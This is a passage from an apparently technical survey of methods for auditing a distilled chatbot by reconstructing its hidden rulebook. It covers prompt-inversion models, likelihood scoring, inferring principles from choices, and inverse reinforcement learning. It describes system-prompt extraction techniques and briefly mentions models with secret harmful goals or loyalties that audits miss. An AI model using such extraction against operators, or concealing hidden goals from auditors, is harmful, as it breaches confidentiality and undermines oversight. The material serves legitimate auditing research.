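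### Models trained to reconstruct prompts

Another approach is to collect many prompts with the outputs they produce, and train a model, called an inverter, to write the prompt from the outputs alone. Training an inverter takes a lot of compute, but using it is quick, and the auditor doesn't have to supply any candidates.

In *Language Model Inversion* (2023), Morris, Zhao and colleagues used an inverter whose input is all 32,000 probabilities that Meta's Llama-2 gives for a single next token. To show that these probabilities contain information about earlier text, they replaced one word in a Wikipedia passage with a synonym. The final probabilities differed slightly even when the word was far back in the passage, and much of the remaining information was in the probabilities of tokens the model was unlikely to choose.

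Morris and colleagues trained their inverter on 2.33 million instructions. It reproduced 27% of new prompts exactly for the base version of Llama-2 and 23% for the chat version. On a dataset of people's requests to AI assistants, which differed from the training data, exact matches fell to 6–7%. Some services hide the next-token probabilities but let users raise the score of a chosen token. Morris and colleagues showed that an outsider can then work out each token's probability by finding the smallest boost that makes it the model's first choice. Repeating this for the whole vocabulary takes hundreds of thousands of queries for one prompt. *Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) used the probabilities from several consecutive tokens instead of one. Its inverter was trained on the probabilities from 16 tokens,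 and its recovery rate rose by 5 to 27 percentage points when it was given those from 32.

A model's ordinary text outputs can be enough to reconstruct its instructions if there are many of them. In *Extracting Prompts by Inverting LLM Outputs*, Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2024) trained output2prompt, a model that reconstructs prompts from outputs, on 30,000 prompts with 64 sampled outputs each. For the chat version of Llama-2, it reproduced 21% of new prompts exactly. Using more than 64 outputs barely helped.

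For system prompts, they trained a second version on 25,000 prompts that GPT-3.5 wrote from descriptions of real chatbots. They collected the 64 outputs with four queries, which asked the chatbot for 16 sentences describing itself, 16 questions a user could ask it, 16 situations in which to use it, and 16 comparisons with ChatGPT. The inverter therefore relies mostly on what the chatbot writes about itself and only slightly on how it treats users.

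*Reverse Prompt Engineering* (Li and Klabjan, 2024) reconstructs a prompt from five of its outputs, without any training. GPT-3.5 first proposes five prompts based on the outputs. The method runs each prompt, measures how many words the new output shares with the originals, and has GPT-3.5 describe the differences and revise the prompt. After five rounds, which take 230 queries in total, the method returns the best-scoring prompt.

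Li and Klabjan's examples show how easily details of an answer can end up in a reconstructed instruction. When GPT-3.5 saw only one answer to a request for start-up ideas, it put "customer service" and "cybersecurity" into the prompt, although they appeared only in the answer. With five answers, it left such details out. In a harder case, the hidden prompt told a chatbot to draw any object the user named and write nothing else. All five outputs were the same drawing of a cat, and Li and Klabjan recovered a request for a drawing of a cat. An auditor who sees five customers receive refunds on kettles could make the same mistake and report a rule about kettles.

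Newer inverters make more use of the target model. In *An Invariant Latent Space Perspective on Language Model Inversion*, Ye, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained only a small component that converts outputs into vectors, then fed the vectors into the target model, which wrote the prompt. The method requires the target model's weights. It matched earlier inverters with 80% less training data, and its wording scores were 4.77 points higher on average.

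In *PTP*, Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026) trained an inverter to write backward. They had the target model continue from each token in its vocabulary, reversed the resulting texts, and trained the inverter on them from scratch to predict the previous token. After some further training on prompts and responses, the inverter can start from the end of a single response and work back through it into the prompt. It can also produce several different prompts for the same response.

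### Matching the wording and matching the meaning

These studies usually report one score for wording and another for meaning. The wording score, BLEU, measures how many short sequences of words two texts share, on a scale up to 100. For the meaning score, researchers use another model to convert each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and then compute the cosine similarity of the two lists, multiplied here by 100.

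| Inverter and test prompts | BLEU | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues, prompts similar to the training data | 58 | 94 |
| Morris and colleagues, requests to AI assistants | 26 | 90 |
| Zhang and colleagues, prompts similar to the training data | 57 | 97 |
| Zhang and colleagues, system prompts written by GPT-3.5 | 37 | 98 |
| Zhang and colleagues, real system prompts | 6 | 90 |

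On real system prompts, output2prompt recovered almost none of the wording, yet its cosine similarity, which measures closeness in meaning, stayed at 90. That is less impressive than it sounds, because in experiments by Morris and colleagues, GPT-3.5 scored 75 by guessing prompts from a few examples, even though its BLEU score was only 3. Cosine similarity also depends on the embedding model. The prompts that Li and Klabjan recovered from a mixed test set scored 90 with one of OpenAI's embedding models and 71 with another.

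Zhang and colleagues also asked GPT-4o whether each recovered prompt was likely to produce outputs similar to the original's. The answer was yes for about 66% of the real system prompts. But a chatbot that refunds up to £500 produces similar outputs to one that refunds up to £50 in most conversations, so a recovered prompt could pass this test with the wrong limit. An auditor would do better to check the recovered rules one at a time, as Gressel and colleagues do with their coverage score.

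### From prompted models to distilled students

These inverters were built for models that still had the prompt in their context, but they should also work after the prompt is gone if the distillation was perfect. The student would then give every reply the same probability as the teacher does with the rulebook in its prompt. An inverter that sees only outputs would receive the same evidence from both models, so it should do equally well on both. The auditor would still have to train it on the starting model, with many different rulebooks in the prompt. An inverter trained on the student's own conversations would learn to reconstruct the customer's message, because that is the only text before the student's replies.

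The argument is valid, but real distillation is imperfect, and some methods depend on behavior that the student is likely to copy poorly. The shop trained its student on customers' messages, few of which ask for 16 sentences comparing the assistant with ChatGPT, so the student may answer output2prompt's queries much as the starting model would. The inverter of Morris and colleagues relies on small differences between the probabilities of unlikely tokens, and sampled replies contain little information about those differences. The inverter may work better on a student trained on the teacher's full probabilities.

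Likelihood scoring changes in a more predictable way. Write π_S for the student's probabilities, and π_A and π_B for those of the starting model with candidate A or B in its prompt. On the student's replies, the average lead of A over B is

D(π_S ‖ π_B) − D(π_S ‖ π_A)

where D is the same divergence as in the distillation loss. The winner is therefore the candidate closest to what the student learned, whether or not the shop wrote it. If the teacher often approved £60 refunds and the student copied it, a rulebook with a £60 limit will beat the real one. That is the right result for an auditor who wants to describe the student, but an auditor trying to prove what the shop wrote would be misled.

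Amram tested the scoring on distilled students, copies of the Olmo chat model that were each trained on the filtered answers from one hidden prompt. The students then answered new questions with no system prompt. With 30 answers, the scoring separated students of the secretly harmful model from students of the ordinary model with an AUC of 0.94, and from students of a model with a secret desire to be the user's friend with an AUC of 0.92. The AUCs for the prompted models themselves were 0.94 and 0.88, so distillation had erased little of the evidence. When GPT-4.1 and the chat model judged the students' answers by reading them, neither scored above 0.54.

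This is good evidence that instructions can leave a measurable trace after deletion, but the task was much easier than the shop's, which is to guess five rules and their exceptions. Amram trained one student for each hidden prompt, each prompt was a single sentence, and the scoring only had to choose between two known candidates. The claim that the learned inverters would work on distilled students is still an inference from the argument about perfect distillation.

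An auditor also can't infer much from the trace about how a student will behave. Amram asked the students of the secretly harmful model questions that made it easy to give harmful advice, such as where to put $20,000 of savings this week, and they were no more harmful than the other students. Hu and colleagues found that two Llama models barely changed their favorite animal after training on their teachers' number sequences, but SALVE could still recover the teachers' favorite from those sequences. An auditor who finds the shop's transcripts could similarly reconstruct an instruction that the student never absorbed.

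However, Amram cites work by Lamerton and Roger (2026), who trained a model to have a secret loyalty that affected it only in narrow circumstances. Audits that relied on the model's outputs mostly failed to find this loyalty.

### Rules that outputs rarely or never reveal

No method that reads outputs can recover a rule that doesn't affect them. If the starting model is already brief, it gives the student's replies the same probability with or without "be brief" in its prompt, and the lead stays at zero however many conversations the auditor collects. Rule 4 can't be recovered either if no customer in the training data mentioned a lawyer, because the student never learned it.

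Some pairs of rulebooks are also impossible to tell apart in practice. Rule 2 and its twin, which expresses the 10% limit as one-eleventh of the shop's own price, recommend the same product at every price. The proof by Hu and colleagues implies that a prompted model would almost certainly still produce slightly different probabilities under the two wordings. But if the difference is 0.0001 nats per conversation, reaching odds of 100 to 1 takes about 46,000 conversations, and distillation probably introduces errors larger than the difference. Suhail and colleagues therefore define the solution as the set of all prompts under which the model's responses are close enough to the observed one. An auditor could also report such a set, much as someone inferring a reward function may have to accept several that fit the same behavior.

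Rule 4 is a different case, because it has a large effect on very few conversations. If one conversation in 2,000 mentions a lawyer, the chance that n random conversations contain no such case is (1 − 1/2,000)^n. This falls to 5% when

n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 1/2,000) ≈ 5,990

For a 95% chance of seeing at least one case where a rule applies, the number of conversations needed is about three divided by the rule's frequency. A rule that applies once in 10,000 conversations therefore requires about 30,000 conversations.

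One case proves little, since the student might have passed that customer to a human anyway. Suppose the starting model passes on 12% of customers who mention a lawyer, and 90% of them when rule 4 is in its prompt. If the student learned the rule fully, each such conversation adds an average of 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.12) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.88), or about 1.6 nats, of evidence for the rule. Reaching odds of 100 to 1 then takes about three of these conversations. Only about three in 6,000 ordinary conversations are of this kind, but an auditor with access to the student can produce three by sending three messages. The auditor should also send the same complaints without mentioning a lawyer, in case the student sends every customer who sounds angry to a human.

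The auditor can use the starting model to choose other messages before contacting the student. For each possible message, they calculate the divergence between the model's replies under two candidate rulebooks, then send the messages with the largest divergence. A question about couriers would help distinguish "never name competitors" from "name no company that is absent from our website", but even thousands of questions about kettles would not. Agents that choose their own test prompts can automate this kind of search.

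Targeted messages help only if the auditor thinks of the right subject. They could list 500 subjects that might trigger a special rule, such as injuries, journalists and unpaid bills, and send three messages about each. That is 1,500 messages, a quarter of the number needed to see one mention of a lawyer by chance, and it covers subjects that customers almost never raise. An arbitrary trigger is much harder to find. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a system prompt that tells a chatbot to act as a historical analyst until the user enters the word "CHANGE", and as a futuristic technologist after that. Their inverter would recover only the historian instruction, and so would an auditor who asked 500 sensible questions about history.

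## Inferring written principles from a model's choices

Likelihood scoring requires the starting model's token probabilities and a supply of candidate rulebooks. An auditor without these can collect pairs of replies, record which one the student favors, and have a language model explain the choices. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) presents an algorithm based on this idea.

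In constitutional AI, a model uses a written list of principles to decide which of two replies is better, and developers train on its decisions. Findeis and colleagues run the process backward. Given the decisions, they look for the list c that maximizes

agreement(p_o, p_M(c)), with |c| ≤ n

Here p_o stands for the original choices, and p_M(c) for the choices a language model M makes with the list c in its prompt. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two match. The list may contain at most n principles, and n was five in most of the experiments. Without a limit, the list could contain a separate principle for every pair and explain nothing.

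### From pairs of replies to a list

The algorithm has five steps:

1. A language model reads each pair with the preferred reply marked and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A clustering program groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The algorithm keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model goes through the pairs again and records whether each principle favors the first reply, favors the second or doesn't apply.
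5. The algorithm drops principles that don't help to predict the choices, and those that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by correct votes minus incorrect votes and keeps the top n.

A language model can then read the finished list and predict the choices in new pairs. The testing in steps 4 and 5 matters most. When Findeis and colleagues skipped it and sampled principles at random, agreement on one dataset fell from 87% to 52%, about chance. To improve the first step, *Democratic ICAI* has several personas debate each choice, since a single explanation can miss some of the considerations behind it.

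Suppose the shop's auditor has 1,000 pairs. "Prefer the shop's own brand" might apply to 300 of them, matching the model's choice in 270 and contradicting it in 30, for a net score of 240. "Prefer the reply that mentions kettles" might apply to only 40, so the 10% threshold removes it. Unfortunately, the threshold also removes rule 4, which rarely applies.

A lower threshold would let accidental rules back in. In one run by Clifford and colleagues, half of the 30 selected principles applied to at most 0.4% of the 520 training pairs, or about two pairs. On average, 88% of a principle's votes were correct on the training pairs, but only 59% were correct on new ones. Adding pairs about lawyers until rule 4 clears the threshold would work better, but the auditor would again have to think of lawyers.

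### Getting choices from a distilled student

The shop's student writes replies but doesn't normally compare them, so the auditor has to construct the pairs. The simplest way is to send each message to both the student and the starting model and mark the student's reply as preferred. The inferred principles then describe what distillation changed and leave out anything the starting model already did, such as keeping answers short.

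An auditor who can see token probabilities could write two replies to the same message and check which one the student assigns a higher probability. Long replies are almost always less probable than short ones because they contain more tokens, so any model would seem to favor brevity. Subtracting the starting model's log probability for each reply from the student's largely removes this effect.

With only black-box access, the auditor could show the student both replies and ask which is better. But the shop trained the student to answer customers, and the student may not judge replies by the rules it follows when writing them.

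A few pairs can be enough if the choices have a common theme. In *Towards Spec Learning*, Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026) used a modified version of the algorithm to turn 20 pairs into a system prompt. They compared a model using this prompt with a model trained directly on up to 1,000 pairs. Across seven datasets, a judge preferred the prompted model's replies 65% of the time, or 62% when the prompt was made from 50 pairs. On a dataset of requests for help with many kinds of tasks, the prompt scored 0.55, barely above chance, while direct training scored 0.70. Krishnan and colleagues think preferences across such different tasks are hard to compress into a few rules. A shop's customer chat covers a much narrower range, so the method should work better there.

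### Tests against known principles

Findeis and colleagues tested their algorithm on choices that followed known rules. They made three datasets, each with three rules and ten pairs per rule. The first used arbitrary tastes: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon ice cream over raspberry. The second favored truthful, helpful and polite answers, and the third reversed those choices.

Across the three datasets, GPT-3.5 reproduced 87%, 92% and 84% of the choices when it read the lists it had inferred, and 38%, 100% and 0% without a list. The lists clearly contained information about the first and third sets of rules. In the second dataset, GPT-3.5 already agreed with every choice, so its 92% there is almost no evidence of whether the list was right. An auditor of a polite and truthful student would have the same difficulty. Auditors should always compare the score with the predicting model's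 score without a list.

Krishnan and colleagues made this comparison on five datasets. A judge that counted how many principles each reply satisfied correctly predicted 80.6% of new choices on average, but the same judge predicted 77.3% without any principles. The principles helped most on secure and insecure code, where they raised accuracy from 45% to 67%. They made predictions worse on two other datasets.

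Findeis and colleagues report that the inferred principles often closely matched the known ones, but their numerical score measures agreement with the choices, and they computed it on the same 30 pairs they had inferred the list from. They also found that lists limited to three principles often missed some of the three rules, while lists of five reliably included them. At least two of the five must then be duplicates or inventions. If both were inventions, the hallucination rate would be 2/5, and Gressel and colleagues' score would fall from 1 to 0.84, before any penalty for length.

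These known rules never conflicted, and they determined the labels without a model having to learn them first. *Pando* (2026) comes closer to the shop's case, because it trains each rule into a model's weights. Each rule is a decision tree that uses ten named fields to give one of two answers. An agent sees the model's answers to ten random inputs and has to predict its answers to others.

Many different trees can fit the same ten answers. Suppose each field had two possible values and each tree checked three fields before answering. There would be 10 × 9² × 8⁴ × 2⁸, or about 850 million, possible trees. Ten answers can form only 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns, so on average about 830,000 trees would fit each pattern. Many of those trees are equivalent, but many others would give different answers for the next input. To choose among them, the agent would need assumptions about which rules are likely,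 or inputs chosen to distinguish the trees.

### Why a list is not yet a decision procedure

Clifford and colleagues split the reconstruction of choices into three roles. A discoverer proposes principles, an annotator decides which reply each principle favors, and an executor turns those votes into a choice. A single language model can fill all three roles, so the executor is easy to overlook.

Each principle has two measures, coverage and accuracy. Coverage is the share of pairs to which the principle applies (unlike the coverage of a recovered rulebook, which counts matching instructions). Accuracy is the share of those pairs for which it selects the preferred reply. These measures don't determine what happens when two principles disagree.

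For the customer who wants a heater for a child's bedroom, reply A recommends the own-brand heater in one sentence, and reply B recommends the safer one and explains why. Rule 2 favors A and rule 5 favors B, and the majority vote that Clifford and colleagues used gives ties to whichever reply comes first. If the discoverer had split rule 5 into "prefer shorter replies" and "prefer full explanations of safety", A would win by two votes to one, so the prediction would depend on how the discoverer happened to divide up the sentences.

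Another executor, priority vote, follows the applicable principle with the highest accuracy. Suppose rule 2 is right on 97% of the pairs it applies to, and rule 5 on 92%. Priority vote would then always choose A, even if the student recommends the safer heater whenever the two rules conflict, because conflicts are too rare to change the averages much. A language model as the executor might choose B because of its own preference for child safety. That prediction could be correct, but the auditor couldn't attribute it to the list.

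Clifford and colleagues measured how much the executor matters on three datasets of people's choices between chatbot replies: AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM (unrelated to the recovery method of the same name). They used six models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek, for 18 combinations, and gave each list 30 principles. They also tried a refined algorithm, ICAI+, which tests candidate principles on a small sample and discards those that rarely apply or are often wrong. If a principle is mediocre, ICAI+ shows the discoverer where it succeeded and failed, and asks for a rewrite. The rewritten principles often contain exceptions. For example, a principle might favor specifics "except when the prompt requests brevity".

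The table gives the percentage of new choices that each executor predicted correctly, averaged over the 18 combinations. Guessing would score 50%.

| Executor | Original algorithm | ICAI+ |
|---|---|---|
| Language model as judge | 64.5 | 65.5 |
| Majority vote | 60.7 | 64.6 |
| Priority vote | 60.1 | 62.5 |
| Many decision trees combined | 61.3 | 64.6 |
| One decision tree | 58.0 | 62.3 |

Refinement raised agreement between the judge and the majority vote from 73.4% to 78.4% and nearly closed their accuracy gap. Clifford and colleagues infer that the judge's earlier lead came partly from using its own preferences to fill in vague or missing principles. An auditor can run the same check by having two executors apply a recovered list and looking for cases where they disagree, which are the ones the list doesn't settle.

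The single decision tree scored low because a tree needs many endpoints to reproduce a majority vote. To match a vote among d principles exactly, where d is odd, it needs at least 2^((d−1)/2) endpoints, which is 16,384 for 29 principles. A fixed order of priority needs only 2d + 1, or 59. People keep trees small so that they can read them, and a small tree tends to look like a priority order. If the shop's auditor fits a small tree to the student's choices and finds safety at the top, that is weak evidence that the student ranks its rules at all.

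Two lists of principles can be equally accurate and still very different. DeepSeek's model and GPT-4o-mini each inferred a list from the same PRISM choices, and the lists predicted 65.7% and 66.0% of new choices, respectively. DeepSeek's list favored replies that express understanding of the user's concern and fully embody a character's traits, while GPT-4o-mini's favored replies that invite the user to elaborate or include practical advice on cash flow. An auditor therefore can't treat a good score as proof of having found the actual reasons behind the choices. Clifford and colleagues picked this pair because the scores were so close, so it doesn't show how often such a match occurs.

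Different models can interpret the same principle differently. When two models agreed that a principle applied, they agreed on which reply it favored only about 72% of the time. One model judging the same cases twice agreed with itself 81% of the time. A model may also fail to apply a principle that conflicts with its own preferences. Findeis and colleagues reversed people's choices on AlpacaEval and had GPT-4o infer lists of principles from the reversed choices. Using these lists, GPT-4o predicted 66% of the reversed choices, while GPT-3.5 predicted only 39%. Rule 2 sometimes calls for the more expensive product, so a judge that favors the customer's interests could underestimate how often the student follows the rule.

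The format of the principles matters too. Krishnan and colleagues wrote the same kind of principles either as numbered rules or as a paragraph describing a character. Against the directly trained model, the paragraph won 70% of comparisons and the numbered rules won 47%.

Accuracy may exceed about 65% for a distilled student, since the people in these datasets followed no common rulebook. But a model's choices are not necessarily easier to explain. *AutoRule* (2025) extracted rules from two datasets and found that the rules agreed better with people's choices than with a language model's. The datasets also differ in other ways, so who made the choices may not be the only cause.

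A stricter alternative is to write the recovered rules as a program. *Auditing Safety Preference Supervision with Recorded Derivations* (2026) does this for eight rules used to label safety preferences. Each case has one of ten topics and nine yes-or-no attributes, so there are 10 × 2⁹ = 5,120 possible cases. A solver confirmed that no two rules with different verdicts apply to the same case, and found 476 cases with no applicable rule. The same check on the shop's rules would flag the conflict over the heater. The auditor could then put 20 such conflicts to the student and, if it recommends the safer product in 19 of them, add "safety beats own brand" to the description.

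### Estimating priorities from many conflicts

Several projects estimate a model's priorities by giving it many dilemmas in which values conflict. In *Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?*, Chiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) drew 16 values from Anthropic's constitution and OpenAI's Model Spec, and gave models 3,000 dilemmas with two possible actions each. In one, an AI discovers that another AI has exaggerated the results of an experimental drug, but reporting this would deprive dying children of treatment. Choosing to report it counts as a win for truthfulness over protection. Chiu and colleagues used these wins to rank the values by Elo rating, a system best known from chess.

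Care ranked among the top three values in Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices, but tenth in GPT-4.1's. Rankings based on choices were more consistent across settings than the rankings the models gave when asked directly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet both ranked privacy 14th of 16 when asked, but it came first in their choices. An auditor who wants to know whether safety takes priority over the own brand should therefore test the student with a choice about a heater before trusting its answer to a general question.

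Tim, in *brief explorations in llm value rankings*, used a similar approach on 43,960 of the requests that Zhang, Sleight and colleagues had built around pairs of conflicting values. The Bradley–Terry model gives each value i a strength θ_i and sets

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ_i − θ_j))

For Grok-4, "dramatic craft" had a strength of 3.69 and "narrative restraint" −3.41, so the first is almost certain to win. For GPT-4.1-mini, the difference was only 1.73, which gives the stronger value about an 85% chance of winning. The strengths correctly predicted 88.1% of new contests for Grok-4 but only 62.4% for o4-mini, so some models have a much more stable order of values than others.

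The formula assumes that each value has the same strength everywhere. Rule 2 breaks this assumption. The model should choose the own brand when it costs 9% more but not when it costs 11% more, and no single strength for "loyalty to the own brand" can express that. Tim also found that rewriting borderline requests to appeal to a model's favorite values generally didn't affect whether it refused them, and suggests that training can instill firm rules that override values. The £50 refund limit may work the same way. An auditor who ranks generosity highly among the model's values could then predict almost every refund decision correctly but still be wrong about a £51 refund.

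Priorities also depend on how researchers measure them. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) compared ten models' answers to an abstract questionnaire with their choices in concrete conflicts. In the conflicts, the models tended to give broad social values less priority and practical, personal values more. *Implicit Values Embedded in How Humans and LLMs Complete Subjective Everyday Tasks* (2025) examined how models completed 30 ordinary tasks, without asking them about values. On 27 of the tasks, the values expressed differed significantly between models, often even between versions of the same model. The shop's auditor should therefore use realistic customer messages and repeat the tests if the shop updates the student.

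An auditor with the weights may be able to read a priority from the student's internal activity. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) presents a method that predicts which of two values will prevail in a reply, including for pairs whose outcomes were left out of its training data. On those pairs, the AUC ranged from 0.69 to 0.81 across five models. The method worked better on conflicts involving helpfulness or autonomy than on conflicts between two protective values. The heater case is of the first kind, since helpfulness to the shop conflicts with a customer's safety, but nobody has shown that the method works for a rule as specific as the shop's.

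### Changing one concept at a time

Principles inferred from existing choices may fit those choices without having guided them. Findeis and colleagues found that people on Chatbot Arena chose the "overly lengthy" reply in 57% of the cases where that description applied. Those people may have liked length, or the longer replies may have contained more useful information, and it is impossible to tell which from the choices alone.

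The shop's logs could mislead an auditor in the same way. Suppose every own-brand kitchen product costs up to 10% more than its rival, and every own-brand garden product costs at least 20% more. The rule "Recommend the own brand for kitchen goods" would then predict the student's recommendations exactly as well as rule 2, however many conversations the auditor collects. The auditor can tell the two rules apart by changing the prices in two conversations. If the own-brand kettle now costs 20% more than its rival, rule 2 predicts that the student will stop recommending it. If the own-brand hose now costs only 5% more, rule 2 predicts that the student will start recommending it. The kitchen rule predicts no change in either case.

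Kalibhat, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Controlling Model Behavior via Constitutions for Atomic Concept Edits*, automated this kind of experiment. An atomic concept edit adds, removes or replaces one concept in a prompt. For example, replacing the man in "a man and his son playing frisbee" gives "a woman and her son playing frisbee". The method works in four stages:

1. A language model lists the concepts in a prompt, along with others that could plausibly be there, and proposes edits.
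2. The target model responds to each edited prompt, and an automatic rater records whether a chosen behavior occurred.
3. A language model summarizes the results as a list of good and bad strategies for producing the behavior. Kalibhat and colleagues call this list a constitution.
4. A second model uses the list to predict the effect of other edits, and its mistakes guide revisions of the list.

One task was to make models fail at simple systems of equations. Revising the list raised the accuracy of predictions about unseen edits from 69% to 76% for GPT-5, and from 55% to 69% for o4-mini. Using a list to choose up to four new edits raised the share of problems that GPT-5 failed from 13% to 62%, and the share that o4-mini failed from 10% to 87%. The lists differed between models. For example, irrelevant extra variables made GPT-5 more likely to fail but had little effect on o4-mini or Gemini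 2.5.

Using a list raised the success rate by an average of 186% across 14 combinations of model and task. A few very large gains account for much of this average. For the three image generators, the increase was between 9% and 23%, because unguided edits already succeeded most of the time.

In another task, the rater checked whether a reply had fewer than 50 words, but the editing model was told only that there was a length limit. The resulting list for GPT-5 raised the success rate from 33% to 86%. Kalibhat and colleagues found that successful strategies included indirect ones, such as changing the tone or the required structure, so a list can work well without containing the number 50. The shop's auditor might likewise learn that the student approves small refunds without learning the largest amount it will approve. An auditor who suspects a limit can easily find it, though. If the limit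 is between £1 and £100 and the student applies it consistently, halving the range with each request locates it to the nearest pound in seven requests. If the student is inconsistent, the auditor can repeat each request several times and look for the amount at which approvals drop sharply.

Editing can introduce its own errors, because the editing model may change more than intended and a mistake by the rater can look like a change in the target's behavior. Someone also has to choose which behavior to measure, although the concepts that a language model adds in the first stage could help with rules like rule 4. For example, if the model were asked what else might appear in a complaint about a broken kettle, it might well suggest a mention of a lawyer.

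Edits can also reveal behavior that the student had before distillation. The auditor should test the starting model with the same edits and attribute an effect to the shop's training only if it is larger in the student.

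## Inferring a reward function from behavior

A reward function gives every reply a score, so it settles conflicts between principles that a list of them may leave open, as with the heater for a child's bedroom. Developers use reward functions in reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model so that it earns more reward. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from an agent's behavior and looks for a reward function that would explain it.

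The method suits tasks that people can do but can't fully describe. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of driving. Abbeel and Ng could drive, but doubted that they could state exactly how they weighed a safe following distance, a reasonable speed and a slight preference for the middle lane. The shop's auditor has a similar problem, since the student's replies reflect trade-offs that nobody has on file.

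### Three ways to fit a reward

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, described an agent that moves between states by taking actions. In a conversation, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ per step. Write a₁ for the action the agent takes in each state. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018) explains, the agent's behavior is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

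(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state, P_a holds the probabilities of moving from one state to another under action a, and I is the identity matrix. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the agent can expect from each state if it keeps taking action a₁. The condition therefore means the agent could never do better by switching to another action.

Many reward functions make the observed behavior optimal, including one that is zero everywhere and so makes all behavior equally good. To choose among the rest, Ng and Russell preferred rewards that make the observed action much better than the next best one, and rewards that are small and mostly zero. These preferences are the researchers' assumptions and aren't inferred from the agent's behavior.

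Abbeel and Ng developed a maximum-margin version. They assumed that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, and searched for the weights as follows:

1. Average each feature over the observed behavior.
2. Pick any other policy (a way of choosing actions) and average its features too.
3. Find the weights, within a size limit, under which the observed behavior beats every policy collected so far by the widest margin.
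4. If the margin is close to zero, stop.
5. Otherwise, use reinforcement learning to find the best policy under those weights, add it to the collection and return to step 3.

Suppose the shop's auditor tracks only two features, how often replies recommend the shop's own brand and how long they are. The student recommends the brand in 70% of replies and averages 40 words per reply, while the starting model recommends it in 40% and averages 120 words. The first weights favor recommending the brand and keeping replies short. The best policy under these weights recommends the brand in every reply and uses almost no words. This overshoots the student's 70%, so the next weights penalize recommending the brand. The next policy never recommends it and still uses almost no words.

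The search now stops, because no weights make the student better than all three policies. A random mixture can match the student's averages exactly by using the starting model in 33% of conversations, the policy that always recommends the own brand in 57% and the one that never does in 10%. But the mixture behaves nothing like the student, and the last weights the search found penalize the own brand. Abbeel and Ng acknowledge that their algorithm may not recover the true reward, and guarantee only that the resulting policy performs about as well as the expert. That is enough for someone building a self-driving car, but an auditor needs the weights.

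*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) models the probability of a course of action as proportional to e raised to the power of its reward, so one extra point of reward makes it about 2.7 times as likely. The auditor guesses a weight for each feature, calculates how often each feature should then appear, raises the weights of features that the student shows more often than predicted, and lowers the others. When the predicted and observed averages match, the result is the distribution with the greatest entropy, which assumes as little as possible beyond those averages. A reward of zero no longer fits all behavior, because it predicts that the agent acts at random. According to *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), these methods have scaled to complicated environments, unlike Bayesian ones.

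### The reward implied by two models

A chatbot doesn't begin by choosing at random, since it already has habits from earlier training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers typically train a reward model on people's choices between replies. They then adjust the chatbot to maximize

average reward − β × D(π ‖ π_ref)

where π is the trained model, π_ref is the starting model, D is the same divergence as in the distillation loss, and β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best possible solution is

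π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

where r(x,y) is the reward for reply y to message x, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(x,y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x)

The last term depends only on the message, so it is the same for every reply to that message. An auditor who can see both models' probabilities can therefore calculate each reply's reward, up to that constant, without running any search.

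For example, a customer complains about the price of a kettle, and there are three possible replies. The table uses β = 1 and sets the last term to zero.

| Reply | Starting model | Trained model | Reward | Reward if the auditor assumes a uniform starting model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names a cheaper shop | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.92 | −0.51 |
| Suggests waiting for a sale | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.11 |
| Offers the own-brand kettle | 0.2 | 0.5 | +0.92 | +0.41 |

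The first reward is log(0.2/0.5), or −0.92. An auditor who doesn't have the starting model might assume that it gave each reply a probability of one-third, and would then get log(0.2/0.333), or −0.51. This mistake doesn't change the order of the replies here, but it can in other cases. If the starting probabilities were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the trained ones 0.45, 0.3 and 0.25, the rewards would be −0.29, 0 and +0.92. The uniform assumption would give +0.30, −0.11 and −0.29, which reverses the order, because the trained model still names a cheaper shop most often, though less often than it did before training.

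The auditor usually doesn't know β either, and doubling the assumed value doubles every inferred reward. They also can't compare scores between replies to different messages. Adding 10 points to the scores of all three replies about the kettle would leave the trained probabilities unchanged, so the auditor can't tell from the scores whether training favored kettle sales over refunds.

The log ratio for a whole reply is the sum of the log ratios for its tokens, which helps the auditor find the words that raised or lowered it. In the earlier example of a reply beginning "You could also try", training raised the probability of "our" from 50% to 85% and cut that of a rival's name from 30% to 5%. The next token therefore adds 0.53 to the sum if it is "our" and subtracts 1.79 if it is the rival's name.

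### Students that copy instead of optimizing

The derivation assumes that training maximized a reward minus a penalty. The shop instead trained the student to copy the teacher, and nobody scored the student's replies.

Any two models that can write the same replies have a log-ratio. If the auditor treats the student's log-ratio as a reward, the student maximizes it perfectly, but a model fine-tuned on random text would also maximize its own log-ratio perfectly. A perfect fit is therefore no evidence that the student is pursuing a goal.

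For a distilled student, the log-ratio has another meaning. If the distillation was perfect, the student's probabilities equal those of the starting model with the rulebook s in its prompt, so

log [π_S(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] = log [π₀(y|x,s) / π₀(y|x)]

The right-hand side is how much higher the real rulebook would score than an empty prompt in likelihood scoring. A score of +0.92 means the rulebook made the reply 2.5 times as likely. The score measures how much the rulebook changed the student's behavior, which may differ from how much the shop wanted the reply. For example, if the teacher began most replies with an apology that no rule required, apologies score well.

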